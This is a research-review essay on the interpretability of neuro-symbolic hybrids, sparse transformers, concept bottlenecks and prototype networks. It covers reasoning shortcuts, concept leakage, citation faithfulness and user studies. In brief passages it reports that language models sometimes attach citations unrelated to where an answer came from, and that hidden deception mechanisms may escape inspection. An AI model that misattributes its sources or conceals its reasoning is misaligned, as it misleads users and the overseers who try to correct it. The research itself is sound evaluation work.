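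For small models, this reply refutes the claim in Wentworth's title. It supports the case for a hybrid only if the readable part lets the network be smaller or do less. DeepProbLog's addition program partly meets this condition, because its network has to recognise digits but not learn to add. A neural-backed decision tree doesn't meet it, because it regroups the final scores of a full-sized network.

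Structure can also help when a model has too many parts to read. One commenter argues that almost any limit on how a model computes leaves less to inspect. If researchers discovered that a network was doing Bayesian inference on a huge diagram, that would be great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Anyone who builds a Bayesian model knows from the start that it does Bayesian inference. Someone replying in the same thread partly accepts the argument but notes that a neural network and a Bayesian diagram are both circuits that restrict which parts can affect which.

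Designers can also choose a readable hypothesis space, the set of models that a learner is allowed to consider. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming says most program-learning systems do this. Bayesian program learning, for example, can describe a character only as strokes and the ways they join. A learner for sales figures might be limited to trends, repeating cycles and sudden jumps. Replacing the word "cycle" with a random string would make that model little harder to understand, because anyone could plot that part of it and see it repeat. The commenter thinks such restrictions may reduce capability for low-level visual patterns, but not for how the parts of an object such as a chair fit together. That is a reasonable argument for hybrids that use a network for the low-level patterns.

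Sceptics doubt that this will scale. A program that modelled the whole world would need facts about tyres, social customs and ways of approaching a maths problem, and it might be a billion times more complicated than one for drawing characters. Defenders point to large symbolic systems that already work, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Perhaps no one understands the whole of any of these systems, but people can divide up the work of checking them. However, people wrote these systems using existing theories of motion, light and disease, so the examples show that a large model can be readable, but not that a learned one will be.

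### Whether the subject matter is to blame

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that networks are hard to interpret mainly because of what they learn, not because they store it in matrices, which are large tables of weights. People can write about anything that exists and many things that don't, so a model that predicts text well has to represent an enormous range of things. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model that predicts text as well as transformers do, as measured by perplexity, will be very hard to interpret at first. Matrices may even be one of the easier forms to study, because researchers can copy them exactly and read every number, whereas even measuring the strength of a connection in a brain is hard.

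This argument would help explain why hybrids look most readable on narrow tasks. Koh and colleagues needed ten concepts to grade knee x-rays, while Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 named concepts and still needs a component without named concepts to predict text.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) thinks that a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that it would eventually look like noise as it learned and modified itself. Transformers already show part of this pattern, since a simple training procedure produces complex models. Wyeth also cites a theorem by Shane Legg that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself, where a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A perfectly compressed file also looks random, because any visible pattern would allow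 further compression.

Wyeth describes the essay as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support, and the mathematics proves less than the title suggests. The theorem rules out a small model of a complicated subject, but not a large, well-organised one. A telephone directory, for example, is complex in Legg's sense because no short program could produce all its numbers, yet anyone can look up a number in it. A useful model also doesn't have to be perfectly compressed, since extra length can sometimes make it clearer, as in the readable edition of the Riemann proof.

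According to a comment on Wyeth's essay, either programmers write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the code, which makes the code enormous, or the program learns them. If the program learns them, its being short and elegant is weak evidence that what it learns will be interpretable, because GPT-3's learning procedure was simple too.

Designers still have some control over how a program stores what it learns. For example, they can build a network from modules that exchange only a few values. Fully connecting 1,000 units to another 1,000 takes a million weights. Dividing both layers into ten separate groups of 100 reduces this to 100,000, and a reader then knows that no unit directly affects units in another group. A concept bottleneck also limits what one part of a network passes to another.

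Training can work around such limits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early design called softmax linear units, which made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active neuron suppressed the others. As a result, more neurons each represented a single recognisable concept. But the suppressed neurons still held weak mixtures of many concepts, and a later rescaling step could amplify these mixtures, a problem similar to concept leakage.

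Some people argue that researchers never tested hand-built structure fairly. Chess programs played well for years using hand-written features to judge positions, before neural networks replaced those features. Hand-built methods may only have taken longer to produce good results, and researchers may have abandoned them because networks succeeded sooner. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and the builders of Cyc had far less success with everyday knowledge. Language models could now supply much of the labour that such projects lacked, though people would still have to check what the models wrote.

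### Reading the network directly

The alternative to building hybrids is to interpret ordinary networks as they are, or to train them to be easier to interpret. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. They look for features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, and for circuits, the connected parts that carry out a task. A major obstacle is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

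Barez and colleagues report substantial progress, including methods that trace which features led a model to produce a particular word. These methods often replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, which raises the old problem of fidelity and faithfulness. For instance, the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the substitute.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained readable models from the start, so they needed no substitute. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. The models predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was frozen at its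 average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether a single or a double quotation mark closes a piece of text. It has 12 parts and 9 connections.

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
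3. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists could also cause errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers used the circuit to predict an error on new inputs, which is strong evidence that they understood it, even though the model's designers had not named any of its parts.

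Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The three circuits they studied closely each took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple stories. Its neurons track grammar and the states of characters, but a model of that size can't represent abstract reasoning.

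Sparse training can also help researchers study an existing network. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert between its internal values and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

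Barez and colleagues warn that current interpretability methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and that someone who finds nothing dangerous in the examined part may wrongly conclude that the whole model is safe. Careful explanations can also be incomplete. Researchers proposed one account of how small networks learn a type of algebra, a second group replaced it with another, and a third group found both incomplete. AI agents that investigate other models have not yet clearly done better with interpretability tools than by studying the models' behaviour alone.

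A hybrid has an advantage over direct interpretation of a neural network, because part of its calculation is an explicit program. DeepProbLog's program specifies that two digits are added, so nobody has to discover it. But direct interpretation can examine the neural front end, which a hybrid leaves opaque, so the two approaches are partly complementary.

### Which premises experiments can test

A calculation doesn't depend on the names of its variables, but a simple experiment could measure how much those names help people. Researchers could give one group a small model with correct names, a second group the same model with random strings as names, and a third group the model with misleading names. All three would predict its outputs and look for a planted mistake. If Wentworth is right about the power of labels, the third group should be the most confident in its answers when it misses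 the mistake.

Researchers have tested whether small size helps, with mixed results. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews an experiment in which people answered more slowly and less accurately when models were larger. In another, students found larger models easier to comprehend on a subject they were expected to know well, but preferred smaller ones on an unfamiliar subject. The paper also reports its own experiment, with 1,002 judgements on pairs of rules. On two of four datasets people found longer rules more plausible, and on the other two length made no significant difference. These results count against treating the number of conditions as a measure of interpretability, although people may find a rule plausible without being able to use it.

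Labels can also be tested. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when a single weight matters, then checked the description by switching the weight off. Suppose this raises a model's average error from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the error to 2.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the description does not apply should recover little, for example 10% if the error falls to 2.009. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. To pass, a description must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text. The second condition rules out descriptions that fit almost everything.

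The table shows how many nonzero weights had a description that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These results fit Wentworth's warning about labels. In the ordinary models, about one weight in eight had a description that seemed to work, but hardly any of them were reliable on new text. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

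The results also suggest that some parts are harder to check than others, depending on whether they do one recognisable job. A label gives the person checking a part a place to start. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had to generate 100 candidate descriptions for each weight, whereas a concept called "bone spur" already has a description and labelled x-rays to test it on.

The two models trained on simple stories also bear on 1a3orn's claim about subject matter, because they had the same architecture and learned from the same stories, yet reliable descriptions were about six times as common in the sparse one. Gao and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since their sparse and ordinary models predicted the same code equally well. Structure clearly matters, at least for small models. The broader prediction, about any model that predicts text as well as the best transformers, remains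 untested because these sparse models are far weaker. One readable model that performed that well would refute the prediction, but failing to build one could only support it.

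## Tests of whether the readable parts mean what they say

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that a description of a single weight can seem right on one set of texts and fail on another. The names, pictures, rules and citations in a hybrid are claims of the same kind, and researchers can test them on a trained model without human readers. Such a test can prove that a claimed meaning is false, but it can't show whether a meaning that passes helps anyone understand or use the model better.

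### Right answers from wrong symbols

In a reasoning shortcut, a model gives correct answers and obeys its rules, but its symbols have unintended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Only the final decisions have labels, so the network has to learn what the two symbols mean from those decisions.

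Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees a red light or a person. The table compares an ordinary car with an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

| What the camera sees | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
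| Both | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |

No amount of training data for the ordinary car would expose the error, because its decision is right in every row. But a passenger who asked why the car had stopped for a pedestrian would be told that there was a red light. The trace is faithful to the symbolic step, because the rule did produce the decision from that symbol, but the reason it gives is false. Similarly, a formal proof that the car stops whenever its pedestrian symbol is true would protect nobody if the symbol never responded to pedestrians.

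A network can take cruder shortcuts when its training labels are less informative. Marra and colleagues describe a digit addition task with three images, where the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network can satisfy this rule by classifying every image as a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

### Answer accuracy beside concept accuracy

Researchers test for shortcuts by hiding the symbols' labels during training, then using those labels to score the model's symbols separately from its answers. The usual measure is the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

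Marconato and colleagues trained several hybrids to add handwritten digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits, so its traces would have shown valid arithmetic on the wrong digits. A network trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

The gap was smaller but still large on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashboard-camera images with 21 labelled concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the driving decisions and 39.4 on the concepts.

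*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks of this kind into a benchmark called rsbench. The table compares DeepProbLog, which had no concept labels, with a concept bottleneck model that had them for a small share of the examples.

| Task | DeepProbLog, answers | DeepProbLog, concepts | Bottleneck, answers | Bottleneck, concepts |
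|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | 94 | 6 | 89 | 44 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 87 | 25 | 36 | 59 |
| Simulated traffic scenes | 80 | 49 | 60 | 61 |

The bottleneck's symbols were better but far from reliable. Its answers on the last two tasks were poor because, according to Bortolotti and colleagues, its final weighted sum was too simple for the tasks' rules.

They also switched the traffic task to the ambulance's rules. DeepProbLog's score fell from 80 to 62, and the bottleneck's from 60 to 45. A classifier built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, fell only from 90 to 81, even though its concept score of 43 was the lowest of the five models tested. Its concepts came from a post-hoc probe, which adds noise, but the result still suggests that a concept score may not predict how well a model will cope with new rules.

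These figures show that a high score for answers is no evidence that the symbols are right. They don't measure how common shortcuts are in everyday applications, because the benchmark's designers chose tasks that provably permit them.

### When the intended meanings can be identified

Whether a task permits shortcuts is partly a matter of counting. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, set out the method. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in an input, let α be a scheme that turns each true combination into the one the network reports, and let β be the rule that turns a combination into an answer. Then

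$$\text{shortcuts} = \big|\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}\big| - 1.$$

The 1 is for the intended scheme, which reports everything correctly.

Suppose the car has three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. Of the eight combinations, only a green light with no red light and no pedestrian means "go". The other seven mean "stop", so the network can substitute any of them for any other without changing the answer. That gives 7⁷, or 823,543, ways to label the combinations that always produce the right answer, and all but one are shortcuts. By contrast, a rule that doubles the first of two yes-or-no concepts and adds the second gives a different answer (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination. It has no shortcuts because confusing any two combinations would change the answer.

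Many tasks fall between these extremes, and whether they allow shortcuts depends on the training examples. Suppose a network learns to read digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could misread 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 is also 9 and 1 + 4 is also 5. Two further examples remove every shortcut.

1. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly.
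2. Then 4 + 5 = 9 settles the 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 settles the 3.
3. Finally, 3 + 2 = 5 settles the 2.

This argument assumes that one network reads each image separately. If it reads both images together, it can swap the first digit with the second without changing any sum. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with training data that covered every pair of digits. They trained DeepProbLog repeatedly until they had 30 models with nearly perfect answers. Of these models, 96.7% had learned a shortcut when the network read both images together, but none had when it read them separately. The original DeepProbLog addition program reads them separately, so if its training data covers every pair, its digit outputs can be trusted to represent the digits in the images.

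A network that reads each input separately can still mislabel the inputs. If the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, a network that calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0 will always give the right answer.

A network can learn what each symbol means more easily when the rule treats the symbols differently. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) presents a system that combines given rules with learned ones, and tests it on artificial aerial images with a rule for wildfire risk. Under this rule, an area has fuel for a fire if it is forest, or if it has dry vegetation and there is wind. Given the full rule, the network learned to recognise both forest and dry vegetation accurately from the risk labels alone. This is probably because forest counts as fuel on calm days and dry vegetation does not, whereas red lights and pedestrians always lead to the same decision.

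*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also traces shortcuts to such symmetries and examines when a set of rules permits only the intended reading. Designers can check this before training, and rsbench includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts. If there are none, under certain assumptions any DeepProbLog model that fits unlimited data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. One assumption is that each input determines its concepts, which may not hold for a blurred photograph. Training data is also always limited in practice.

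Models that learn their rules as well as their concepts can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. It can represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for all of these pairs but returns −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, so the rule is wrong even though the concepts are sensible. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the theory to such models and found that even combining several remedies often fails to make the concepts and rule identifiable in practice.

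### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. On the dashboard-camera images, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its decision score from 71.4 to 68.2. Part of the original accuracy therefore seems to have depended on symbols that did not mean what their names suggest. Many images lacked the annotations needed to explain a left turn, and the remedy failed there.

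For the sums of even or odd digits, Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies: labeling some concepts, penalizing the use of too few different symbols, and requiring the network to rebuild the image from its symbols. Each on its own left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1, but all three together raised it to 96.2. The same combination raised the score of the network with the semantic loss only to 47.2, so a remedy that works for one hybrid may not work for another.

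Training on a second task can be more effective. In another experiment, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned from sums alone, and 99.8 when it had to predict both the sum and the product. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers but not their order, so far fewer misreadings fit the training data. Few applications have such a useful second task.

Designers can also add a rule to the program. If the car's program includes a rule that red and green lights never appear together, the network can no longer classify a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. This requires no new labels, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first, and it can't help with addition, where no rule is missing.

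In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) borrow from example-based methods. They label a few examples of each concept and make the network's reading of a new input depend on how similar the input is to those examples. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple shapes. On the dashboard-camera images, neither this method nor ordinary concept labels prevented all of them.

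Ordinary hybrids tend to be confident even about badly mistaken concepts. Where a shortcut remains, a method called bears can at least flag the concepts it may affect. The method trains several networks that all give good answers but are encouraged to differ in how they use the symbols, then averages them. For example, one network might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. The averaged model then has low confidence in both concepts but high confidence in green lights, on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. Averaging doesn't give the symbols the right meanings, but it helps readers decide which parts of an explanation to distrust and shows researchers which concepts to label next.

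Checking the symbols afterwards and renaming them takes even less effort. This works if the network has only shuffled the names, for example by assigning the symbol for 8 to every 4. It can't separate two digits that the network has merged into one symbol.

### Concept values with extra information

A shortcut gives a symbol the wrong meaning. In concept leakage, a symbol may have the right meaning but also carry extra information. Suppose a bird model gives "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A reader would take both values to mean that the wing is red, but the model's second stage can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. The name "red wing" doesn't explain why 0.97 should indicate one species and 0.91 the other.

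In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They then used the network's two output values to predict whether other digits were even or odd. The correct values for those other digits are both always "no", so they contain no information about the answer, but the predictions were better than chance. The network's output for whether a 2 was a 4 evidently varied slightly with the shape of the 2, enough to help identify it. They also found that the obvious remedies did not fully work.

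Later studies measure leakage directly. One way is to compare how much the model's concept values reveal about the answer with how much the true labels reveal:

$$\text{leakage} = I(\hat{c}\,;y) - I(c\,;y),$$

where *I* is information in bits, *ĉ* stands for the model's values, *c* for the true labels and *y* for the answer. Suppose there are four equally common species and one concept, which is true of two of them. The true label narrows the choice from four species to two, which is 1 bit. If the model's value settles at a different level for each species, it identifies the species completely, which is 2 bits. The extra bit is leakage.

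*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score of this kind and a second one for the information that concept values carry about each other. Both scores strongly predicted how a model would behave when someone corrected its concepts. Leakage therefore matters to a doctor who edits a value as well as to one who only reads it. It may also explain why one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models predicted slightly less well when given the true concept values.

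Rounding every value to yes or no removes the small differences, but it can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the leaked information was making up for the missing concepts. Even after rounding, a network trained jointly on concepts and answers could output a false "yes" for a concept when that helps to identify the class. A compromise is to limit how much information the values can carry, as in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*.

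Another test is to check which part of the image a model uses to predict a concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied heat-map methods to trained bottlenecks and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A model might predict a bird's wing colour without using the wing, because it has identified the species from some other part. The bird labels used by Koh and colleagues encourage this, since they give every bird of a species the same attributes. This evidence is weaker than that from the digit test, because heat maps can misrepresent a network.

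### Whether the matching patch is the one used

When a prototype network matches a patch of a new image to a stored patch, researchers can separately test whether the two patches resemble each other and whether the match depends on the highlighted area.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested the first claim on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* In one experiment, they made small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph so that a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's stomach instead. In another, they used JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks that people rarely notice. These marks changed the network's similarity scores between patches. The network's measure of similarity can therefore differ greatly from how similar two patches look to a person.

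The first experiment relied on deliberate tampering, so it shows that such mismatches can happen but not that they are common. The second is more worrying in practice. If one hospital compresses its scans more than another, a network could match scans by hospital while the display suggests it matched them by disease. Training on images with varied compression can reduce this particular problem, but someone has to think of the problem first.

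The second claim runs into a difficulty because of how image networks compute features. Each of ProtoPNet's patches is 32 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, but the network computes the patch's features from a much larger area, which can extend over most of the picture. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) developed measures of this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They altered the image outside the highlighted area and found that the prototype's match often changed. They also proposed a way to compensate for this dependence during training.

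The method that draws the box can be wrong too. In *Sanity Checks for Patch Visualisation in Prototype-based Image Classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found that the standard displays of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree did not correctly identify the areas that mattered. Other methods of tracing the match back to the pixels did better. They point out that a misplaced box can make a model look biased when it isn't. The ProtoTree that seemed to recognise catbirds by a green leaf may therefore have used the leaf or something next to it. Covering the leaf and running the model again would give better evidence than the picture.

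### Rules after rounding

Like soft decision trees, many systems that learn logical rules train with graded values and then round them to produce a readable rule. If rounding changes the answers, the printed rule describes a different model from the one that achieved the reported accuracy.

In an example from Bizzaro and Daniele, a unit chooses between two conditions, *a* and *b*. Condition *a* has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.7, while *b* has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 0. A common type of soft logic multiplies each weight by its condition's value, which gives 0.42 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Since 0.42 is below 0.5, the output counts as false. But if the weights and values are rounded first, the unit selects *a*, which is true, so the output is true.

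Their own system replaces multiplication with the smaller of two numbers and uses the larger of two numbers for "or". The unit's output is then

$$\max\big(\min(0.6,\,0.7),\ \min(0.4,\,0)\big) = 0.6,$$

which counts as true, as it does after rounding. This always holds, because picking the larger or smaller of two numbers never moves a value across one half. The printed rule therefore has perfect fidelity to the trained rule layer.

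The comparison of systems used 12 tabular datasets and a visual version of tic-tac-toe. In the visual game, images of handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s stand for X, O and a blank square, and the only label is whether X has won. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Task and system | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, an earlier rule learner (MLLP) | 87 | 84 |
| Tables, Logic of Hypotheses | 85 | 85 |
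| Visual tic-tac-toe, a network of learned logic gates | 96 | 37 |
| Visual tic-tac-toe, Logic of Hypotheses | 97 | 99 |

The average loss of accuracy on tables is modest, but some losses are larger. On a chess dataset, the earlier system fell from 83 to 74. The gate network's fall from 96 to 37 makes its readable version useless as an explanation of the accurate one. An ordinary neural network averaged 89 on the tables, about four points more than the lossless rules, which fell furthest behind on the two datasets with the most classes.

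The tic-tac-toe result also tests whether the symbols mean what their names suggest. Bizzaro and Daniele did not specify which of the image network's three outputs should stand for X. They named each output afterwards, based on what it responded to, and evaluated the rule using those names. A score of 99 would be hard to reach if the names were wrong. In 4 of 30 training runs, the system found exactly the eight winning lines that a person would write down.

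An exact rule can still be too long to read. When Logic of Hypotheses and an earlier system both had to produce rules as lists of alternatives, the earlier system used an average of 119 alternatives for a bank marketing dataset, each with about six conditions. Logic of Hypotheses used 14. On most of the other datasets, the earlier system produced the shorter rules.

### Whether a citation supplied the answer

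A reader can check whether a cited page supports a sentence in a language model's answer, but can't as easily tell whether the model got the sentence from that page or added the citation afterwards.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations in answers written by four search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rates.

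Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for when a model writes a sentence from its weights and then attaches a citation to it. They designed an experiment to detect this and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

This matters most to someone who wants to correct the system, because deleting an outdated page will not change an answer that came from the weights.

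Removing a source tests whether an answer depends on it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that repeatedly leaves out random parts of the retrieved text and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. It then cites the parts whose removal lowers that probability most. If leaving out a page lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.2, the model relied on that page. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model had another basis for the answer, which could be its weights or a second page with the same fact. Leaving out both pages would show which.

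## Experiments with people

Removing a page from a language model's sources can show that an answer depended on it, but not whether a reader would have noticed that the answer was wrong. Testing that requires an experiment in which people use the model's output. People who see a model's predictions and explanations often do better than people working alone, but this may only be because the predictions are good. To measure what the explanations add, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without the explanations.

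### Clear models and hidden ones

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes experiments with 3,800 participants on functionally identical models. The models differed only in how many input features they used and whether people could see how they worked.

People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. When the model made a sizeable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much to take in. The models contained no neural network, but the result is still a reason for caution about hybrids, because a study that measures how well people can predict a model's output doesn't show how well they can catch its mistakes, or the reverse.

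Van der Waa and colleagues found similarly mixed results in *Evaluating XAI*, a 2021 experiment on decision support for people with diabetes. Some participants saw a rule that explained the system's advice, some saw an example, and some saw the advice alone. The rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. But both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than the advice alone.

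### Judging a model's predictions about birds

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the largest set of experiments on prototype hybrids for *HIVE*, with 19 studies of 50 people each, recruited online. They tested four methods of explaining image classifiers. GradCAM draws a heat map for an ordinary network after training. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so its heat maps show the actual evidence for each class. The other two were the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

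In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names in both tasks, so people had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge of birds. The last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

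| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. An explanation that exposes errors should produce a large gap between the first two columns. The gap is about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 18 for BagNet, 5 for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet did best by this measure, although its users still accepted more than half of its mistakes. In the second task, the post-hoc heat maps did best. But when the ordinary network was wrong, people using its heat maps picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

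The BagNet results show that even a simple rule can be hard to apply. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heat map. When Kim and colleagues asked people which of four species the model had chosen, they only had to find the map with the most red and least blue. They identified the model's choice for 50.4% of its correct predictions and 30.0% of its wrong ones. The maps contained all the information people needed, but those for the leading species looked too similar.

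The experiments compared participants' results with guessing rather than with a group that saw no explanations, because without species names that group would have had nothing to go on. The experiments therefore measure how much people could get from an explanation on its own. They don't show whether someone who also knows the predicted species would do better with the explanation than without it.

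### Why people struggled with ProtoTree

Kim and colleagues had to simplify ProtoTree for their experiment because the full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final task, participants saw the model's choices at all but the last two nodes. At each of these two nodes, they decided whether the prototype was present in the photograph, and their answers led to one of four species. They chose the correct species 33.8% of the time.

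In the first task, participants judged 53.6% of ProtoTree's predictions correctly, which is not distinguishable from guessing. In another version, Kim and colleagues asked participants to mark the first step they disagreed with, and the score was 52.8%. Unfamiliarity with decision trees can't explain these low scores, because the same people scored 86.5% on questions about a simple tree.

The comparison with prototypes is a more likely cause. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph, and their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's scores. ProtoPNet's scores had no significant relationship with people's ratings either. These results support Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the network's measure of similarity can differ greatly from a person's. Although the tree is readable, people can't follow it if they can't tell why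 the model classifies a prototype as present.

One remedy is to show several examples of each prototype, because a single picture doesn't reveal which of its properties the model matched. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents ProtoConcepts, a modification that turns each prototype from a single point in the network's feature space into a small region. The model can then display any training patches that fall inside the region, and people can look for what the patches have in common. Accuracy barely changed. With one image network, ProtoPNet scored 78.0% both with and without the modification.

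Ma and colleagues tested this with about 50 people per method. For each of ten photographs, participants saw explanations for the model's two leading species and had to say which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with the original ProtoPNet, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would score 50%. The choice was harder than most of those in Kim and colleagues' experiments because a model's two leading species usually look alike, but that is also when a birdwatcher would most want help.

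People liked the explanations more than these scores justified. In Kim and colleagues' studies, participants rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after they saw how they had scored. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. If a company asked its customers whether they valued explanations, they would clearly say yes, even if the explanations did not help them catch errors.

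### Reading the path through a neural-backed tree

Wan and colleagues ran surveys on their own neural-backed decision tree (NBDT). In one, each person saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. Some people saw the path through the tree, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", without the final step. Others saw heat maps and class probabilities from an ordinary network. People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with the heat maps.

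The tree's users were right 39.5% of the time and the other group 14.5%, which Wan and colleagues describe as nearly three times better. Picking one of the three images at random would succeed about 200 times in 600, so the tree's users did about six points better than guessing, and most of the threefold advantage comes from how badly the other group did. That group scored so far below chance that something in the display must have steered people towards the images that the network had classified correctly.

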